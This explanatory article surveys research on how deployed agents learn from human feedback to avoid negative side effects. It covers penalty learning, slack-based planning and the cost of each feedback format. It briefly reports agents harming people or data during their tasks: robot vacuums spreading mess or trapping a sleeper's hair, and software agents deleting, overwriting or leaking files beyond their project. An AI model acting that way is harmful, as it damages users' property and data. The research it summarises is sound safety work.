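# Teaching deployed agents to avoid side effects through human feedback: how many answers it takes, in what format, and at what cost to the supervisor

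## Why agents cause side effects, and why learning from people is hard in real systems

A robot has to push a box across a room as fast as it can. A rug lies in the robot's direct path, so it pushes the box over the rug and leaves the rug dirty. By the standard its designers gave it, the robot has done its job perfectly. Researchers in artificial intelligence call the dirty rug a negative side effect, which is an undesired effect of an agent's actions that is not part of its task and that its model leaves out. An agent is any machine or program that chooses its own actions towards a goal, including robot vacuum cleaners, self-driving cars and programs that edit files. One remedy is to let people tell the agent, once it is at work, what to avoid. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) used the box and rug example to test this remedy in simulation in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of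 Autonomous Systems in the Open World*.

Researchers usually describe the robot's problem as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent makes a series of choices. A state *s* describes the situation at one moment. In the box example, it includes the robot's position, whether the robot is pushing the box, and the type of surface in its current cell. An action *a* is a move the robot can make. The transition function *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The reward *R*(*s*, *a*) is a number that scores each action in each state. In this example, the reward penalizes only time, and every move takes one unit.

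A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its value from a given state is the reward for the next action plus the value of whatever follows:

*V*(*s*) = *R*(*s*, π(*s*)) + γ Σ *T*(*s*, π(*s*), *s*′) *V*(*s*′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states and γ, a discount factor below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value. The best policy for the task alone, before the agent knows anything about side effects, is its task policy. Suppose the straight line takes ten moves and the way round the rug takes fourteen. A reward that counts only time puts the straight line ahead, whatever lies on the floor. The robot in this version of the example can tell rug from bare floor perfectly well; its model just attaches no cost to the difference.

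The formal definition covers more than the rug example. Saisubramanian and colleagues define a side effect as an event that occurs with some probability when an agent follows a trajectory, or sequence of states and actions, in a given environment. They then limit their method to effects that appear immediately after a single action. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) uses only this narrower definition, "immediate, undesired, unmodeled effects". The restriction is practical because a person can answer a question about one action in one state only if the harm belongs to that action. The method does not cover damage that builds up over many crossings and cannot be split into a sum of separate amounts.

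### Side effects and failures

A robot vacuum cleaner can foul the floor it is cleaning and still pass a test of whether it finishes its job. Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects*, a public repository of cases from news reports and research papers, includes an example from American homes in 2016 and again in 2019. A Roomba ran over dog mess, continued its cycle and smeared the mess around the room. Under "task completion", the entry lists a finished cleaning cycle.

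The line between a side effect and a failure at the task is not always sharp. Oregon State University also lists the self-driving cars that stopped in Boston in 2018 because seagulls in the road would not move. A driver had to take over, which looks much like plain failure. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar still count the case as a side effect in their 2022 AI Magazine survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. The rule against running into obstacles matched what users wanted, but the car didn't know that it could edge forward and startle the birds. An agent can therefore cause side effects even when its goal is right. Most of the research, however, deals with harm that leaves the task intact, because designers find that kind harder to spot.

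*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and exploits in which software agents overwrote, deleted or leaked files. 42% of the reports involve harm outside the project the agent was working on.

### Why designers cannot write the list in advance

A designer can add a penalty for damaging the rug, but not for side effects the designer hasn't thought of. Models and simulators include what the task requires and leave out much of the world. The survey in AI Magazine points to two old problems: nobody can state every condition on which the normal result of an action depends (the qualification problem), and nobody can state every indirect consequence of an action (the ramification problem). Limited computing power is another reason to leave details out, since each one makes planning harder.

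Machines also end up in places where nobody tested them. In South Korea in 2015, a Roomba caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and the fire department had to free her. A design that was harmless in the laboratory became a hazard in homes where people sleep on the floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that this problem emerged only after the product had reached Asia.

People differ in which side effects they mind. *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) reported a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 183 valid responses about each of two machines: a robot vacuum that sprays water on the wall as it cleans the floor, and a self-driving car that takes potholes fast and brakes harshly at stop signs. Tolerance varied with the person and the severity of the effect. Respondents would put up with mild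 to moderate effects but wanted as few of them as possible. The formal definition in the box-pushing study allows for these differences by making the penalty for a side effect depend on the trajectory, the environment and the user's tolerance setting. A designer knows neither the user nor the environment when the product leaves the factory.

### Properties that decide what an agent can learn

The severity of a side effect determines whether an agent should stay in service while it learns to avoid it. If a car cannot recognise a construction worker's hand signals, its designers have to rebuild the model and evaluate it again before the car returns to the road. A car that splashes pedestrians can reasonably keep driving while it learns. Saisubramanian and colleagues conjecture that many side effects are bad enough to need attention but not bad enough to suspend the service, but they give no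 count.

Reversibility matters when an agent learns about harm by causing it, because irreversible harm remains after the agent has learned to avoid it. A mark on a wall can be painted over, even if the robot needs someone else to do it, but a broken vase stays broken. Harm to files also varies in how easily it can be reversed. In the 2026 collection of incidents, some losses took one command to undo and 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring a backup, while nobody can make a leaked password secret again.

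A side effect is avoidable in an environment if some policy completes the task with zero probability of causing it. If the rug covers the entire floor, no such policy exists, and the robot can only choose the least harmful route. Even an avoidable side effect may not be worth avoiding. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that the owner may prefer some dirt on the rug if going around it takes ten times as long. Only the user can say how much delay is acceptable.

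How often an agent causes a side effect depends on where it works. A harm that is rare across all customers may happen daily for a few of them, such as a household whose floor is mostly rug. If people are asked for feedback on randomly chosen situations, those situations will seldom include the rare ones that cause this harm.

A robot may detect a scratch it left on a wall without knowing that anyone objects to scratches. If a person tells it that they do, it needs to observe only the conditions that cause scratches, not the scratches themselves, just as the box-pushing robot needs to observe the type of surface under it. Without human feedback, an agent would need far more general knowledge of the world to recognise side effects.

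### The difficulties as researchers stated them in 2022

People have the knowledge the agent lacks, so the obvious approach is to ask them. In their AI Magazine survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that learning from feedback "produces good results in many problems", citing six papers. One of these, *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), describes a simulated delivery robot that had to learn which doors and road crossings on a campus it could manage alone and where it needed human help. It came close to the best possible division of labour after about 275 feedback signals when it repeated a single delivery, and after about 375 when the deliveries varied. Every signal came from help the robot needed anyway, so nobody had to answer questions just to train it.

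The survey gives several reasons why learning from people is hard in real systems. An agent may need many answers before its behaviour improves, or it may learn efficiently only from answers in a certain format, such as a person replacing the agent's action with a better one. Collecting feedback is generally expensive, especially when the format "requires constant human oversight or imposes significant cognitive overload on the user". Feedback may also be biased or late, which affects what the agent learns. Finally, the agent and the person may have different models of the same situation, so the person may not understand the agent's questions, although researchers generally assume they will.

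The survey included no new experiments, so support for these claims depends on what other studies had measured by then, and that evidence is uneven.

The format of feedback affected how well a robot learned to avoid side effects in a simulation by Saisubramanian and colleagues, who compared formats on a 15-by-15 grid. Correcting the robot's actions reduced side effects with few answers. Asking about randomly chosen actions reduced them significantly by 500 answers. Demonstrating the task did not always minimise them, even as the number of answers grew.

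Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) found in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* that different feedback formats introduce different biases, and that these biases affect which side effects the agent identifies. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) had already measured the problem in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to catch falling fruit in a computer game, then moved it to a version in which some of the fruit was bad, a difference the agent could not see. A program that knew the right moves stood in for the human. The agent had to predict in which situations its own choice would be a dangerous mistake, and the researchers scored its predictions from 0 to 1 with a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

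With feedback on randomly chosen situations, the agent scored 0.99 on situations it had not met before. With demonstrations or corrections, it scored between 0.45 and 0.48, because that feedback covers only situations that come up during play and misses whole regions of the game. These figures are for a strict judge that accepted only the best move; corrections did somewhat better under a lenient one. However, Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that a real person would not comment on situations drawn at random.

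The mismatch between the supervisor's and the agent's descriptions of the world had also shown up in experiments. Ramakrishnan and colleagues illustrate it with a car whose simulator contained no ambulances. To that car, a road with an ambulance and one without are the same state, so a perfectly consistent supervisor will appear to give contradictory answers. Saisubramanian and colleagues deliberately created the same problem by removing the surface type from the robot's training features, leaving only whether it was pushing the box. Approval on bare floor and disapproval on the rug then applied to the same description, and the robot became worse at avoiding side effects. These experiments show that the mismatch is harmful, but how to find a description that serves both parties remained, in the survey's words, "largely an open problem".

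The claims about the human supervisor had much less evidence behind them. The budget in the box-pushing study counts queries or answers, but not the time and attention each one takes. Saisubramanian and colleagues reason that corrections require constant oversight, which many settings cannot provide, and that people may find it hard to judge a single action in isolation. Both points are plausible, but the researchers did not measure anyone's time or effort. The concern about late answers was also untested in this work. The box-pushing method requires immediate feedback, Saisubramanian listed delayed and noisy feedback as a direction for future research in 2021, and Anand and Saisubramanian still assumed in 2024 that any feedback given is immediate and accurate.

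The 2021 survey did involve actual people, who said they were willing to help a machine reduce its side effects and considered feedback the simplest way to do so. This is encouraging, but agreeing on a questionnaire to give feedback does not show that someone would still be willing after hundreds of questions.

### Collect, generalise, replan

All these difficulties apply to the method in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020). The method is a three-step loop, and the agent starts out knowing nothing about its side effects.

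The agent first collects feedback on its actions, from a person or by exploring. It then fits a predictive model to that feedback, so that an objection to one patch of rug carries over to patches it never asked about. The result is a penalty function, a learned estimate of how bad the side effects of each action are in each state. Saisubramanian and colleagues state that this step assumes side effects correlate with features already in the agent's model. The agent then plans again using the penalty. The task keeps its priority and its original reward, so the designers don't have to completely redesign and retest the agent every time somebody finds a new side effect. Avoiding side effects becomes a second objective, which the agent may pursue only within the slack, the largest loss in task performance that the user allows. If the slack covers the four extra moves, the robot with the box now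 goes round the rug.

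## Turning feedback into a penalty and a new plan

Whether the robot goes round the rug depends on which moves it predicts will do harm, based on a limited number of answers, and on how much of its task it gives up to avoid them. More feedback usually improves the predictions, but it cannot help a robot whose planner makes this trade-off badly.

### From answers to penalties

Each answer becomes a labelled example consisting of a state description, an action and a penalty. In the box-pushing study, Saisubramanian and colleagues set the penalty at 10 for pushing the box over a surface where it does severe harm, 5 where the harm is mild and 0 elsewhere. People who only approve or object don't supply a number, so the researchers gave every accepted action a penalty of 0 and every rejected action the maximum of 10. Mild and severe harms therefore get the same penalty.

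The next step is to train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on the labels. A decision tree sorts each case through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the robot is pushing the box and whether the floor is rug, and ends at a predicted penalty. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the labels, and the forest averages the trees' predictions, so a few odd labels distort the result less than they would with a single tree. Saisubramanian and colleagues chose the forest's settings by threefold cross-validation. They trained it on two thirds of the labels, measured its error on the remaining third, repeated this until each third had served as the test set, and kept the settings with the smallest squared error. Any other method that predicts a number could replace the forest. Anand and Saisubramanian instead use a forest that predicts a category (no harm, mild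 or severe), which they convert to a penalty of 0, 5 or 10.

The choice of features largely determines how far each answer generalizes. The only inputs to the box-pushing forest are whether the robot is pushing the box and which of three surfaces it is on. That makes six possible descriptions for a grid of 225 cells, so an objection to one patch of rug carries over to the others. If the forest also received the robot's coordinates, it might learn that a particular corner is bad, and the robot would need answers from all over the room. The drawback is that two rugs with the same description get the same penalty, even if one is much more valuable.

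The task reward stays separate from the learned penalty, so errors in the penalty cannot corrupt the reward. The two also have different units, such as minutes of delay and the cost of cleaning a rug. An owner can usually say how many minutes of delay are acceptable, but would struggle to say how many minutes it is worth spending to avoid one dirty patch.

### A weighted sum or a strict order

The planner still has to bring the two together. One way is to add them up. Anand and Saisubramanian's robot optimises

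*R*(*s*, *a*) = θ₁ *R*ₜₐₛₖ(*s*, *a*) + θ₂ *R*ₕₐᵣₘ(*s*, *a*),

where the weights θ₁ and θ₂ set the importance of each part. The alternative is a lexicographic order, named after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before it considers the second. The planner finds the best possible value for the task, keeps every plan that falls short of it by no more than the slack, and picks the plan with the lowest penalty among those.

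Suppose the robot with the box has a third route, which clips a corner of the rug. Each rug cell carries a penalty of 10, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The sums leave out the discount factor for simplicity.

| Route | Steps | Rug cells | Total at penalty weight 1 | Total at penalty weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10 | 3 | 40 | 11.5 |
| Corner | 12 | 1 | 22 | 12.5 |
| Clean | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

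At a weight of 1, the clean route has the lowest total. At 0.05, the straight route does, so the robot crosses the rug even though it has learned the penalty perfectly. As the weight rises, the best route changes from straight to corner at 0.1 and from corner to clean at 0.2. Nobody could guess these thresholds without knowing the lengths of the routes, and the thresholds change when someone moves the furniture. With a strict order, the owner instead sets a slack, which is the number of extra steps they will accept. A slack of 4 permits the clean route. A slack of 2 permits only the corner and straight routes, and the corner route does less harm.

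A weighted sum also does not limit how much worse the robot can do at its task. Anand and Saisubramanian set both weights to 1 and concluded that their method did not affect the task substantially. But in a simulated room with vases, the average cost of reaching the goal rose from 36 for a robot that ignored side effects to 63 for one that had learned about them. A robot that knew the true penalties averaged 54. In a simulated city where the robot could damage grass, the cost rose from 36 to 49. Both increases exceed the 15% slack that an owner might have set.

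Some plans cannot be selected with any penalty weight. If the corner route took 13 steps instead of 12, for example, either the straight route or the clean one would have a lower total at every weight. A slack of 3, however, would select the corner route. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, proved a related result for problems in which the order of priorities changes from state to state. In their four-state example, the desired plan requires a weight of one third on the first objective in some states and two thirds in others, which a single set of weights cannot provide.

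The weighted sum works with any ordinary planner, and it is the natural choice when someone knows the exchange rate, for instance because a cleaning firm charges by the square metre. In the box-pushing study, a weighted-sum planner did badly with penalties learned from answers, however many answers it had. It did much better with the true penalties and sometimes matched a fully informed agent, so the learned penalties explain part of its poor performance. Saisubramanian and colleagues had also adapted the planner from a method with different assumptions, so the experiment does not settle which approach is better in general.

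### Estimating the slack

An owner may not know how much delay a clean route requires. Saisubramanian and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. Solve the task alone and record its value. In the example, the best route takes 10 steps.
2. Disable every action that causes a side effect, by setting its transition probabilities to zero.
3. Solve the task again with the actions that remain. The best route now takes 14 steps.
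4. Take the difference, which is 4. This is the smallest slack that avoids the side effect altogether.

If step 3 has no solution, the algorithm returns infinity, because the side effect is unavoidable. The owner then has to choose a slack, which the robot uses to do as little harm as it can. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the agent in Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) instead stops work when it cannot avoid a side effect. Stopping makes sense when nobody would accept the harm, but it sacrifices the task to keep a rug clean, which the owner could also do by moving the rug.

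Saisubramanian and colleagues set the slack at 15% of the task's cost in their tests with unavoidable harm, because the algorithm had usually returned a smaller slack when harm was avoidable. That figure reflects their maps and is a poor default elsewhere. In the three-route example, 15% of 10 steps is 1.5 steps, which isn't enough for even the shorter detour.

The proof that the algorithm finds the smallest sufficient slack assumes that the harmful actions are known exactly, but a deployed robot has only the forest's predictions. The slack will be too small if the forest misses a rug, and too large or infinite if it flags harmless actions. Because the predictions are averages over many trees, they are seldom exactly zero, so an engineer has to choose a threshold below which an action counts as harmless.

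The algorithm also does not weigh each further reduction in harm against the extra steps it requires. In the example, the first two extra steps spare two cells of rug and the next two spare only one. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their planner will use up all the slack for a tiny improvement, and that many owners would not want this. It would be sensible to show the owner the three routes with their costs and let them choose. In the researchers' tests, raising the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated value tended to reduce side effects, while the cost of the task changed only slightly.

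### Slack for the whole trip and slack for each step

So far the slack has applied to the whole trip. Many planners, however, work through one state at a time and need a limit they can apply there. The planner by Wray and colleagues, on which the box-pushing method builds, considers only those actions in each state whose task value is within an allowance η of the best action's, where

η = (1 − γ) × slack.

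In the worst case, the agent gives up η at every step forever, and its discounted losses add up to η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ). Setting this sum equal to the slack gives the formula and ensures that the total loss never exceeds the slack.

The rule limits the loss at each step, but a detour concentrates its loss in a few steps. At a discount factor of 0.95, a slack of 4 becomes an allowance of 0.2 per step. Suppose the robot is ten moves from the goal and steps sideways to start going around the rug. The sidestep adds at least two moves to the trip, which lowers the discounted return by about 1.17, nearly six times the allowance. The planner therefore discards the sidestep before it compares any penalties, and the robot pushes the box straight over the rug. It does this even though the whole route around the rug would lower the discounted return by only about 2.2 compared with the straight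 route, well within the slack of 4.

*Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences* (Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein, 2015) found that a plan made under the per-step rule can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan the slack allows, according to *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022). The 2015 paper's remedy is to apply the slack once, at the start of the trip. The planner first solves the task without considering the penalty, adds the slack to the cost of the best plan, and then minimises the penalty with that total as an upper limit. In the example, the limit is 14 steps and the robot takes the clean route. Some plan always meets this limit because it starts from the best achievable cost, whereas a limit picked in advance may be impossible to meet.

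The remedy has two drawbacks. The first is that the best plan may involve chance. With a slack of 3, a robot that must commit to one route takes the corner route and crosses one rug cell. If it instead chose between the corner route and the clean one with equal odds, it would take 13 steps and cross half a rug cell on average. Some owners will prefer a predictable robot, and the second drawback is that finding the best plan without chance is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem.

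Finding a new plan also takes computing time. The standard method, linear programming, covers every state, including those the robot will never visit. Miura and colleagues avoid this by expanding only the states that promising plans reach. On a simulated racetrack with 74,636 states, one version of their search cut planning time from 884 seconds to 19. On a smaller track, where most states mattered, their search was sometimes no faster.

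In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023) compared the side effects of applying the slack at each step with those of applying it to the whole trip. They put a robot in a tiny room where it had to cross a rug, and let it wrap the box in a protective sheet at a cost of 5, which was within the slack of 5. The per-step planner never wrapped the box, even with a perfect model of the harm, because at the study's discount factor of 0.99 its slack at each step was only 0.05. The planner that applied the slack to the whole trip wrapped the box and kept the rug clean.

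Larger rooms gave the same result. On a 15-by-15 grid, the per-step planner with perfect knowledge soiled the rug in about 97% of 10,000 simulated runs, whether the slack was 15%, 20% or 25%. The whole-trip planner found no acceptable plan at 15% and caused no harm at 20% or 25%.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 2022 study, which states the same per-step rule but reports success. In its driving test, a slow move has a cost of 2 and a fast one a cost of 1, and the car avoids splashing people by slowing down at puddles. A trip from corner to corner of the 15-by-15 grid takes 28 moves, so a slack of 15% is about 4 in total. That allows 0.2 per step, but a single slow move adds 1. The study's planner presumably applied the rule loosely. Wray and colleagues had said that users could relax it in practice, but this gives up the guarantee on the task. Anyone adopting such a planner can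 repeat the wrapping test, in which a single action uses up all the slack. If the robot has the true penalties and still doesn't take that action, its planner is dividing the slack among the steps.

### What more answers cannot repair

Even a sound planner fails if the robot's features leave out whatever makes an action harmful. Suppose the features don't include the surface, and 30% of the pushing moves in the training data crossed the rug. All pushing moves then look the same to the robot, and the best single prediction for them is the average penalty of 3. The predicted penalty is then 30 for the straight route, 36 for the corner route and 42 for the clean route. Because fewer moves now mean a lower predicted penalty, the robot takes the straight route over the rug, whatever the weight or slack. A forest that predicts categories would instead label every pushing move harmless, because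 most of them are, and the robot would carry on as before. A thousand more answers would only make the estimate of the average penalty more precise.

Slack estimation also fails. If it disables every action with a positive predicted penalty, it disables all pushing and reports that harm is unavoidable, even though a harmless route exists.

The box-pushing robot became worse at avoiding side effects when it lost its surface feature. Saisubramanian and colleagues found the same for a simulated car that kept only its speed feature and lost those for puddles and pedestrians, whether it learned from people or by exploring. Speed still carries some information, since only fast driving splashes anyone. A car with that feature alone can learn to slow down in general, but it will waste slack by slowing down on dry roads.

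A rough description of the harm can be enough. For example, a robot that cannot detect rugs but knows which room it is in could learn to be careful in the living room. But if nothing in the model corresponds to the harm, people can't help much. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, point out that a person may foresee a side effect but have no direct way to add avoiding it to the goal, because the model has no way to represent it. They contrast this with a simulated robot truck that leaks oil and blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. That model records which cells have oil, so a planner can have the truck clean up a few of them on its way to the factory.

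Conflicting labels are a sign that either someone made a mistake or a feature is missing. Showing people the original situations again helps determine which. If they stand by both answers, the team needs a new sensor or a better map before it collects more feedback.

Conflicts also arise when harm depends on what the agent did earlier. Srivastava and colleagues describe a car passenger who tolerates an occasional splash but not frequent ones. The same action in the same state is acceptable the first time and objectionable the tenth, so a penalty that depends only on the current state and action cannot be right. The state could include a count of earlier splashes, but each additional count multiplies the number of states and may make planning impractical. Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, add that an expanded state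 description may bring new risks and require extensive data collection and testing.

Srivastava and colleagues instead train a finite state controller, a small network of nodes that serves as a memory. After each move, the controller receives a few true-or-false facts, such as "high speed" and "puddle with pedestrians", and passes to another node. At the end, it classifies the trip as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful. The planner then plans over pairs of a state and a node, so an eight-node controller multiplies the number of states by eight, however long the history.

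In their box-pushing test, harm was mild if the robot dirtied up to a quarter of the rug and severe beyond that. The researchers trained controllers on 75 labelled trips and tested them on 305 others. The four-node controller was 67% accurate, and the eight-node controller was 91% accurate. With the eight-node controller and a slack of 20%, the robot caused neither mild nor severe harm in simulation. The per-step planner with perfect penalties for single actions caused severe harm in about 95% of runs, but it was handicapped here because it divided the slack and ignored the history.

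The controller depends on people differently than the forest does. Somebody has to judge entire trips, and an engineer has to choose the true-or-false facts in advance, so the method does not solve the problem of missing features. It also handles only a finite number of states. Low and colleagues extend the idea to continuous movement by using neural networks to learn which trips are harmful.

### Checks before release

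A team can test the penalty function on labels kept out of training. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because harm is usually rare. If one move in twenty does damage, a forest that always predicts no harm is right 95% of the time. Srivastava and colleagues therefore also report an F-1 score for each category, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with missed cases and false alarms. Their four-node controller scored only 0.45 on severe harm in the box-pushing test, and the eight-node version scored 0.83.

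Held-out labels have the same gaps as the set they were drawn from. If every answer comes from corrections along the robot's usual path, the test will cover only that path. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' game-playing agents did poorly in situations outside their usual play, and a test set drawn from their own corrections could easily have missed this. Some test labels should therefore come from places the robot rarely visits.

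Good predictions don't guarantee a good plan, so the team also has to test the robot by running it. Saisubramanian and colleagues compare the robot with an uninformed agent that follows its task policy and a fully informed agent that knows the true penalties. A useful measure is the share of the gap between those two agents' penalties that the robot has closed. In the three-route example, the uninformed agent incurs a penalty of 30 and the informed agent 0, so a robot that takes the corner route and incurs 10 has closed two thirds of the gap. Both agents should have the same slack as the robot. With a slack of 2, the informed agent would also take the corner route, and the robot would have closed the whole gap. The team should report how long the task takes alongside the penalty, since a robot can avoid all harm by taking far too long.

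Outside a simulator nobody has the true penalties, but a team can assign a penalty by hand to every cell of one small test room and give those penalties to the robot's own planner. If the robot still does harm that the slack would let it avoid, as the per-step planner did, the fault is in the planning and more feedback would not help. If the harm disappears, the fault is in the learned penalties, and the next step is to check the features and then the answers.

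Tests also need enough runs to catch rare harms. In the driving simulation, the whole-trip planner by Srivastava and colleagues still caused harm in about 5 of 10,000 runs. A test of 100 runs, as in the 2022 study, would miss a harm that rare about 95% of the time.

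## What each feedback format teaches and what it asks of the person

The robot with the box has stopped next to the rug. Its task policy would move it north, onto the rug, while moving south, east or west would do no harm. The supervisor, the person who answers the robot's questions or watches it work, can see all this. The feedback format, which is the form the supervisor's answer takes, determines how much of this the robot learns from one answer.

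| Format | Supervisor's answer | Actions labelled correctly | Actions labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty for north | 10 | North | None |
| Approval of north | No | North | None |
| Correction | East instead | North, east | South, west |
| Demonstration | Goes east | North | None |
| Ranking of north and east | East is safer | North, east | None |
| Ranking of east and west | East, picked at random | East | West |

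The rules that turn these answers into labels come from Saisubramanian and colleagues and, for rankings, from Anand and Saisubramanian. A correction gives the robot a label for all four actions at once, but it wrongly marks two safe ones as harmful. These false alarms slow the robot down because it avoids moves it could have made. If a harmful action is wrongly marked as safe, the robot may ruin the owner's rug.

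### Exact penalties and approval

To learn exact penalties, the robot picks a state and an action at random and asks the supervisor how bad the side effects would be. It stores the number unchanged, which assumes that the supervisor has a consistent scale in mind, but few people do. Someone might rate a soiled rug 10 on Monday and 6 on Friday, and the forest would average the two. Saisubramanian and colleagues treat this format as an ideal case and consider it unrealistic to expect exact numbers for randomly chosen situations.

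With approval feedback, the person answers yes or no instead of giving a number. A strict supervisor rejects every harmful action, so the robot treats a mild splash like a serious one. A lenient supervisor rejects only actions that do severe harm, so the robot never learns about mild harm. If one person in a household is stricter than another, they will give the robot contradictory labels.

In approval with severity, or annotated approval, the supervisor also says whether a rejected action does mild or severe harm. The robot can then assign a penalty of 5 or 10. This works only if the supervisor and the engineers mean the same thing by "mild", and most errors will occur in cases near the boundary between mild and severe.

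Random selection makes all these formats slow. In the example state, only one query in four would concern the harmful move. The supervisor does not have to watch the robot work, though, if the robot can show the situation another way. In the 2026 robot-arm study by Anand and Saisubramanian, a screen played a simulation of a single move and the participant pressed yes or no. Without such a display, someone has to be present for every query, and Saisubramanian and colleagues count approval, like corrections, among the formats that need constant oversight.

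### Corrections and demonstrations

For corrections, the robot follows its task policy while the supervisor watches. If the robot is about to do something unacceptable, the supervisor stops it and names a better action. The robot labels that action safe and every other action in that state harmful. If the supervisor does not step in, the robot labels its own action safe.

The rule assumes that each state has only one acceptable action. Suppose the robot meets many states like the one by the rug, and the supervisor names east, south and west equally often. Each safe action then has a penalty of 0 in a third of its labels and 10 in the rest, which averages 6.7, while north stays at 10. A forest that predicts a number would still rank the safe moves above north, but the slack calculation disables every action predicted to be harmful, so it would find no way to reach the goal. A forest that predicts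 a category would use the majority label and mark all four actions as severe, so the robot would learn nothing. An engineer could avoid this by labelling only the rejected move and its replacement, which in the example gives two correct labels and no wrong ones.

This problem tends not to show up in simulations. Anand and Saisubramanian's simulated supervisor picks among the safe actions and favours those that serve the task best. It will therefore often name the same action in similar states, while real people may be less consistent.

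The rule also assumes that silence means approval. A supervisor who looks away for a moment, or who tolerates too much, teaches the robot that whatever it did was safe. In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021), a robotics study with a simulated teacher, the robot's error fell to a low level in every task except avoiding stairs and chairs, where the teacher's threshold for stepping in was too high.

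If every action in a state does harm, the supervisor names the least harmful one and the robot labels it safe. This steers the robot toward the best available action, but the robot will report a harmless route where none exists, so the owner won't know that moving the rug would help. Annotated corrections add the severity of the robot's rejected action but don't change the other labels.

Demonstrations take less of the supervisor's time. In the 2022 experiments, the demonstrator completed the task from start to goal a limited number of times. The robot compares each step with its task policy instead of copying the person. It marks its own action as harmful where the demonstration and the policy differ, and as safe where they agree. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this "demo-action mismatch" and expect people to find demonstrating easier than supervising or correcting a robot.

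This method assumes that people depart from the robot's plan only to avoid harm. But on open floor, going east then north is as short as going north then east, so a person and a robot will often choose different routes for no reason. If the robot has picked one of three safe actions and the person picks among the same three at random, the robot will wrongly mark its own action as harmful two times in three. The robot also learns nothing about places that no demonstration passes through. In later work, Anand and Saisubramanian partly address this by asking for one demonstrated action in each state the robot selects.

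### Rankings and implicit signals

For a ranking, the robot selects two actions in the same state and asks which is safer. If the supervisor sees no difference, they pick one at random. The robot marks the chosen action safe and the other one harmful.

The four actions by the rug form six pairs. Three pairs include north and produce two correct labels each, while the other three compare two safe actions and produce a false alarm. Most states in most rooms have no harmful action, so every ranking there produces a false alarm. If both actions are harmful, the robot marks one safe. A third button for "no difference" would prevent most of these errors. In other research, people rank whole routes instead of single actions, which they may find more natural, but a preference between routes does not directly label any one step.

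The formats described so far require the supervisor to answer deliberately. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such explicit feedback from implicit feedback, which a system has to infer from signals such as facial expressions. Anand and Saisubramanian's 2024 simulations include one implicit format, gaze. The robot compares the outcome of each action with the person's average gaze direction and labels the action acceptable if the two align. They applied this to Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road with ten cars, using recordings of people's eye movements.

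Gaze feedback requires an eye tracker and a person who keeps watching, but the person doesn't have to answer any questions. Using gaze as feedback assumes that people look where they want the agent to go. But people also look at things that worry them, and a player may stare at an oncoming car because they want to avoid it. Anand and Saisubramanian did not report how well gaze works on its own.

### The 2022 experiments

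Saisubramanian and colleagues tested exact penalties, both kinds of approval, corrections and demonstrations on the box-pushing and driving tasks, with five maps for each task. A program supplied the feedback, with a budget of up to 7,000 queries. The researchers averaged the harm over 100 trials of planning and execution.

When the robot could avoid harm altogether, corrections needed the fewest samples, and strict approval, like exact penalties, cut harm substantially by 500 samples. Lenient approval did worse because it gave the robot no information about mild harm. Demonstrations sometimes fell short even with many samples, because the robot saw too few examples of harmful actions and none from places the demonstrator had not visited, though it still did better than a robot that had learned nothing. Sometimes the demonstrated route was also too long for the robot to follow. If the person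 demonstrates a harmless route of 14 steps and the slack allows only 12, the robot learns that its own route is bad but is not allowed to take the better one.

The sample counts make corrections look better than they are, because an answer that labels every action in a state counts the same as one that labels a single action, and the time spent watching moves that need no correction is not counted.

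The results also depend on which states and actions each format covers, because missing some of them causes an error called sampling bias. Saisubramanian and colleagues mapped how often each format sampled each part of the driving task. Formats that chose states at random covered more of the task, and the researchers attribute those formats' good performance to this wider coverage. Corrections and demonstrations produce sequences of neighbouring states, because each state follows from the one before.

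Corrections did badly in the fruit-catching game, as that reasoning would suggest, but not in Saisubramanian and colleagues' study, which measured something different. Ramakrishnan and colleagues scored predictions across the game, including situations the agent seldom met. Saisubramanian and colleagues scored the harm a robot did on its way to the goal, and corrections come from the route where it had been doing that harm. The box-pushing robot also distinguishes only six kinds of situation, so a short trip can show it most of them. Robots that learned by exploring covered even less ground than those that learned from people and still reduced harm effectively. Saisubramanian and colleagues explain that states near the task policy are often the ones that matter for the task.

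This advantage may not last once the robot replans. Its new route can pass a vase that the old one didn't, in a part of the room where the robot has no labels. Anyone who trains a robot with corrections should therefore watch it again after each new plan.

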